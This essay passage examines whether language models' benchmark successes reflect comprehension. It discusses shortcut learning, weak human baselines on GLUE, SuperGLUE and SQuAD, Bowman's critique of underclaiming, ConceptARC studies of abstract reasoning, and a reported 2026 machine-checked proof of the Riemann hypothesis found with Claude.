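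Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule against crediting high-level abilities where shortcuts suffice, and this rule supports the opposite conclusion. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down the original version for animals in 1903. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the need for it with rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart. This was surprising, since rats have poor colour vision, and it turned out that they were smelling the paint.

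People use shortcuts too. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, Bob learns a chapter by rote and does very well on a multiple-choice history exam, while Alice, who loves the subject and has tried to understand it, struggles with questions about how many elephants Hannibal had. The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses also seem to have used rules of thumb, which left the clues in the dataset.

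Yet researchers seldom apply the rule to the human side of a benchmark. McCoy and colleagues did check whether people's mistakes on HANS fitted the word-matching rules, and found that they didn't. The GLUE human baseline came with no such check. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) complains that critics are far more suspicious of machine performance than of the human performance they compare it with. He calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

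People who pass the test, like schoolchildren, can usually do other things as well, which is a reason to treat them differently from machines. This justifies asking for more evidence from the machine, but not assuming what that evidence will show.

The rule also applies only when the shortcut is an adequate explanation. The clues that Gururangan's hypothesis-only classifier found, for example, do not explain the best full system's whole score. Even when a shortcut does explain the whole score, the rule only justifies withholding credit for comprehension, not concluding that BERT does not comprehend.

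### How good were the human scores?

Whether a system is "superhuman" also depends on the human baseline, and the baselines were often rough. This would be a problem even if no system had ever used a shortcut.

In May 2019, people still led on GLUE as a whole, but BERT already beat Nangia and Bowman's workers on three of the nine tasks. It led by more than 12 F1 points on the task of judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. BERT had trained on 364,000 of these pairs, while the workers had seen 20, plus instructions that Nangia and Bowman struggled to write because they could not find a simple rule that matched the dataset's labels. BERT's lead may therefore have come from learning how this dataset labeled duplicates. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, it scored below the workers.

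They also looked only at items on which all five workers agreed, to remove unclear ones, and the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This comparison favours people, since items on which five people agree are probably easy for people. But there is other evidence that the human baseline was low. On GLUE's grammar task, the crowd workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3.

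Tedeschi and colleagues, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found worse problems in SuperGLUE, where the best systems beat people on six of ten datasets. On seven of the ten, people answered only a sample of the items that the machines answered. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, people answered 100 of the 3,245 items and scored 89.0%, while the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 items, the standard error of the human score is about three percentage points, so the machine's lead could easily be due to chance.

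Pay also varied. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, while those on several others earned $23.75. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay made some of them careless.

Some of the official answers are wrong. One BoolQ passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. Another dataset counts "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. In a third, the system must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Tedeschi and colleagues gave six of its items to 25 people at a language technology conference, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three. For example, most thought "fall" means different things in "fall asleep" and "fell to pieces".

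A careful reader loses points on items like these. A machine does too if the labeling errors are random, but it can learn errors that follow a pattern. In one SuperGLUE dataset, when a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it," the claim "they should abolish it" is labeled false, although we know only what the speaker thinks. Tedeschi and colleagues say that many of the dataset's items follow such patterns, which confuse people but are easy for machines to learn. The same patterns therefore lower the human baseline and give machines a shortcut that raises their scores.

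SQuAD's human baseline was probably too low as well, because people's answers often failed to match exactly over inessential words at the beginning or end. A trained system can learn where crowd workers usually begin and end their answers. Alibaba and Microsoft each announced a lead of a fraction of a percentage point, which is far too small to be reliable given these doubts about the baseline.

Some choices favoured the humans. Both GLUE and SuperGLUE used the majority vote of five workers on most tasks, and five people voting usually do better than one. For the SuperGLUE baselines they collected themselves, Wang and colleagues also admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in training. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They add that, without better comparisons, nobody can claim that people were still ahead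 either.

### When does a correlation stop being spurious?

Some of the disagreement is about what "comprehend" means. Mitchell and Krakauer admit that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition, but they take understanding a text to mean understanding the situation it is about, and they compare this to having a scientific theory. Ptolemy described the planets' movements with a large collection of circles. Kepler made the model smaller by replacing the circles with ellipses, and Newton made it smaller still and explained the ellipses by their cause, gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer think that people understand everyday things through compressed causal models of this kind.

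A person who follows the argument that someone who stole a car at 17 should be allowed to vote also knows several things the text doesn't state. Stealing a car harms its owner, 17-year-olds are not yet fully adults, and governments grant the right to vote. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, knowledge like this may let people learn a new concept from a few examples, use it in unfamiliar situations and reason about what would have happened otherwise.

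GLUE provides a rough test of the first of these abilities. Nangia and Bowman's workers scored 87.1 after seeing 20 examples per task, while BERT scored 68.5 after training on 500. This fits Mitchell and Krakauer's view, although the workers also had written instructions, whereas BERT had only the labelled examples.

Mitchell and Krakauer question whether the words "shortcut" and "spurious" fit a system that has no compressed theories but gets equivalent abilities from correlations. They describe this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". By "competence", Dennett means competent behaviour, which is closer to what Firestone calls performance. Mitchell and Krakauer leave the question open, and suggest that such a system might have a new form of understanding, different from ours.

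The answer depends on whether understanding consists in behaviour or in how that behaviour is produced. On the behavioural view, to understand a sentence is to respond to it correctly in every relevant situation. A correlation is then spurious only if it fails somewhere, and a system that never failed would understand, however it worked internally. On this view, HANS measures understanding directly, at least for one kind of sentence. Understanding is also a matter of degree: BERT lacked it after training on MultiNLI and had more of it after retraining. Mitchell and Krakauer worry that hidden correlations might allow a near-perfect score on any test, but this worry loses much of its force if correlations that worked on every possible test would amount to understanding.

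If understanding requires a causal model, correct answers cannot prove that a system understands, because a different process might have produced them. Failures cannot prove that it doesn't, because it might have a causal model and fail to use it, as in Firestone's example of babies and gravity. The evidence would have to come from inside the system, and none of the experiments on BERT described here examined its internal workings. On this definition, they therefore cannot show that BERT did not comprehend, although they do remove the main reason for thinking that it did.

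## Does the objection hold for later systems and for forecasts?

Most of the systems that failed the experiments of 2017 to 2019 had not outscored people. The systems Jia and Liang tested still scored below people on SQuAD, and BERT, which failed on HANS, scored below them on GLUE. Finding out whether a newer system relies on the same shortcuts requires testing that system.

### Old failures cited against new systems

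Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complains that researchers often skip this step. By underclaiming he means describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows. He led the work on GLUE and co-authored Gururangan's paper on the clues in NLI datasets, so he is not defending the headlines. His main example is Jia and Liang's experiment with misleading sentences. Researchers kept citing it as evidence about current systems, although the systems it tested had none of BERT's pretraining. Bowman compares the best of those systems with two later ones. The table gives the F1 scores he reports, along with the human scores from the original experiment.

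| Test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 | 92.6 |
| One added sentence | 50 | 72 | 77 | 89.2 |
| Worst of several added sentences | 39 | 64 | 69 | 79.5 |

In two years, the worst-case error fell from 61 points to 31. But XLNet-Base was still about ten points behind people, and the added sentences lowered its score by 20 points, compared with 13 for people. Bowman knew of no scores on this test for newer models.

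One paper he criticises, by Tal Linzen, cites Jia and Liang to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Mitchell also cites Jia and Liang in her 2021 essay. Her 2022 article with Krakauer is open to a similar criticism, because it describes PaLM's high scores and then illustrates the problem with BERT, which was by then more than three years old. The article names BERT, so a careful reader won't be misled, but the example is not evidence about PaLM.

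Studies of a model's weaknesses tend to appear long after the model does. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Anyone who surveys such papers will compare the successes of the latest systems with the failures of earlier ones.

Bowman thinks this does harm in two ways. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say that the system understands nothing, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for much more powerful AI, because people will not do the necessary safety research or regulate in time if they don't notice the progress. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should make clear:

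1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is much less capable than the best current systems;
3. whether the test was set up to trick that model or one like it.

The third item is there because researchers sometimes build a test entirely from examples that a particular model gets wrong. That model then scores zero however good it is, and similar models also do badly.

MultiNLI's hypotheses contain clues that reveal many of the labels, so a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of comprehension for a new system too. Bowman's rule doesn't fix that flaw, but it does restrict the further claim that the new system is using those clues.

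### A test repaired and passed again

Mitchell's 2021 column for Quanta Magazine describes one repair to the Winograd schema test and two rounds of progress on it. Winograd schemas are the kind of pronoun puzzle that GLUE's WNLI task is based on. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" means the cup. If "full" becomes "empty", "it" means the bottle.

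Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 and wrote a few hundred schemas that they believed no machine could solve by searching the web. The winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-3 got nearly 90% on a set of schemas in 2020, and by late 2021 the best systems scored about 97% on the set in SuperGLUE, about as well as people. Bowman uses the SuperGLUE set to show how quickly evidence of a failure can become outdated. BERT scored slightly below chance on it, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have tested in the same way, scored 96%.

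Mitchell did not accept that these systems had acquired common sense, because many of the schemas allowed shortcuts, such as the association between "sports car" and "fast". Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had tried to fix this in 2019 with WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences written by crowd workers. They ran a fairly simple AI method on each sentence and discarded those it solved too easily. Systems that had matched people on the old schemas did much worse on the new ones. But within about two years the best systems scored close to 90%, compared with about 94% for people. Mitchell attributes almost all of this improvement to larger networks and more training data.

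She still had doubts, because a large network might use clues too subtle for the simple method to detect. The researchers had also filtered single sentences rather than pairs, which left some sentences without the partners that guarded against shortcuts. A system that always links speed with sports cars will give the same answer to both sentences in a pair and get exactly one right. In a follow-up study that used only complete pairs and required both answers to be correct, the systems were much less accurate than people.

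The filtering could also make machines look worse than they were. WinoGrande's makers used AFLite, which removes examples that weak models solve easily. Bowman warns that this can distort scores by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Part of the initial drop on WinoGrande may therefore have come from choosing sentences that were hard for machines.

By late 2025, WinoGrande was too easy to distinguish between the best models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) expected both OpenAI's o1 and o3 to "ace" it.

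### What does a score predict?

Mitchell's 2021 essay is mainly about overconfident forecasts. At the time, surveys of AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2060. The first fallacy she describes is the "first-step fallacy", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term for the belief that any success in a narrow area is progress along a single line that ends in general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, all of which people had described as steps towards more general AI.

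Systems that did better on SQuAD also tended to do better on other texts. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, using four new test sets in the style of SQuAD. On new Wikipedia paragraphs, they found no sign that years of competition on the same test had inflated the scores. The systems' average F1 fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while human scores fell little or not at all. SQuAD was therefore a good guide to which of two systems was better, but a poor one to how either compared with a person, which was the comparison reported in the headlines.

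A test that ranks systems correctly can still guide research, even if its scores are misleading. This may help explain why the computer scientist Moritz Hardt called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

It is harder to show that progress carries over from one ability to another. Ho and Denain's team tried to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b, and assumed that

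score = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and its score approaches 100% as its capability rises above that. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 published scores, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to fix the scale. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The formula converts these to WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%, so GPT-5 should roughly match people, though this is a calculation from a fitted curve and not a test result.

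The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If this rate continued, the best model would reach about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues call this a naive forecast because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

They also admit that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. But a single number would predict scores badly if skill on one benchmark had little to do with skill on another, and for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average. This is evidence against applying the monkey analogy to language models. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its progress could not carry over to other tasks, whereas a language model can take dozens of different tests and tends to do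 well on either many of them or few.

The scale is also usually a better basis for forecasts than a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared it with AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. The scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

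But time horizons also come from a set of test tasks, so this comparison shows only that results on some tests predict results on others. Models might do well on all of them partly because companies train models on material similar to the tests. And as Dreyfus argued, a steady rise on a scale does not show that continuing to rise would lead to humanlike intelligence.

### Tests of newer models

Mitchell's complaint about names applies to far more than SQuAD and GLUE. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and for some this was just the makers' suggestion that their design better captured what users wanted. A benchmark could still be good if its paper offered no evidence, but its name is not a reason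 to think so. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts in a test of abstract reasoning. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles designed to be easy for people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, one for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% right when it could run code, slightly more than the 73% people scored.

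Beger's team also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by code number and chose the second. This rule fit the examples and gave the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

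The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those had been unintended, the human share of unintended rules would have been about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures rather than numbers, and nobody tested whether they would use the same shortcuts if given numbers. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, although the rule matched the answer in more than 90% of the cases the team examined.

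When the models got pictures, their scores understated what they could do. The o3 model found the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. It often worked out the rule but failed to apply it, which is the kind of gap between competence and performance that Firestone describes.

The study easily meets two of Bowman's three conditions, because it names the models and nobody chose the puzzles to defeat them. But o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and much stronger models had replaced them by late 2026. Beger and colleagues say they did not test newer models.

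In a follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles of this kind and used it to make 1,600 new ones with ten test grids each. They tested newer models, though not the strongest, and only ones that anyone can download. The best model got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. These two figures would be the same if a model either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely. If a model instead had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The results fall between these two cases, as one would expect if models often find a rule that works on only some grids, or find the right rule but apply it unreliably.

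Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models, which the experiments on BERT did not do. They found that a model represents puzzles similarly when they require the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, even when the rules are different. The puzzles did not group as clearly by the concepts the designers had in mind, such as inside and outside. So the models had formed abstractions that apply across many puzzles, but mostly not the ones the test was named for.

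*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also measures consistency, using 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

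Chance alone could explain most of this fall, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors were random. That is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave a model to work alone, but it looks very different from BERT's near-zero scores on HANS. The third part of Bowman's rule also matters here, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The models probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so most of the remaining trouble was with seeing rather than reading.

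### Mitchell's recent views and the Riemann hypothesis

Mitchell has kept her objection but now talks more about how to test AI systems properly. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her account of a keynote she gave in December 2025, she writes that a model's benchmark performance rarely predicts what it can do in the real world. She recommends methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals, such as changing test items in ways that shouldn't matter. She and Martha Lewis did this with letter-sequence puzzles, using a made-up alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

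Another is to look for alternative explanations of a success. Her example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

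In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (March 2026), Riley asked Mitchell whether language models were the best route to something like human intelligence. She answered that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty require analogy and something like a "world model", and that she didn't think language models had this capacity "yet". That answer is about current systems and leaves open whether later ones could differ, whereas her 2021 column said that a machine exposed only to language "cannot" gain the necessary understanding of the world. She also told Riley that she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) summarised her position: AI works through nonhuman mechanisms, and researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

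Both interviews took place before the strongest evidence so far of what AI can do outside benchmarks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day.

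In her account of the keynote, Mitchell quotes other researchers who warn against concluding from olympiad problems that a system reasons about mathematics like a human expert. That warning still applies to conclusions drawn from test scores, but the proof is a different kind of evidence. Claude could not have memorised it, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before, and an argument that only resembled a proof would not have passed the computer's checks. The result also meets Pfungst's condition that the questioner not know the answer, one of several he set, although Alpöge did guide the approach.

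Mitchell could rightly reply that the proof is no evidence that Claude reads a novel or a contract better than a person does, and that it does not show whether Claude reasons as mathematicians do. But the proof makes it much harder to explain the general success of such systems by shortcuts, and harder to dismiss their rising mathematics scores as no progress toward human-level intelligence.
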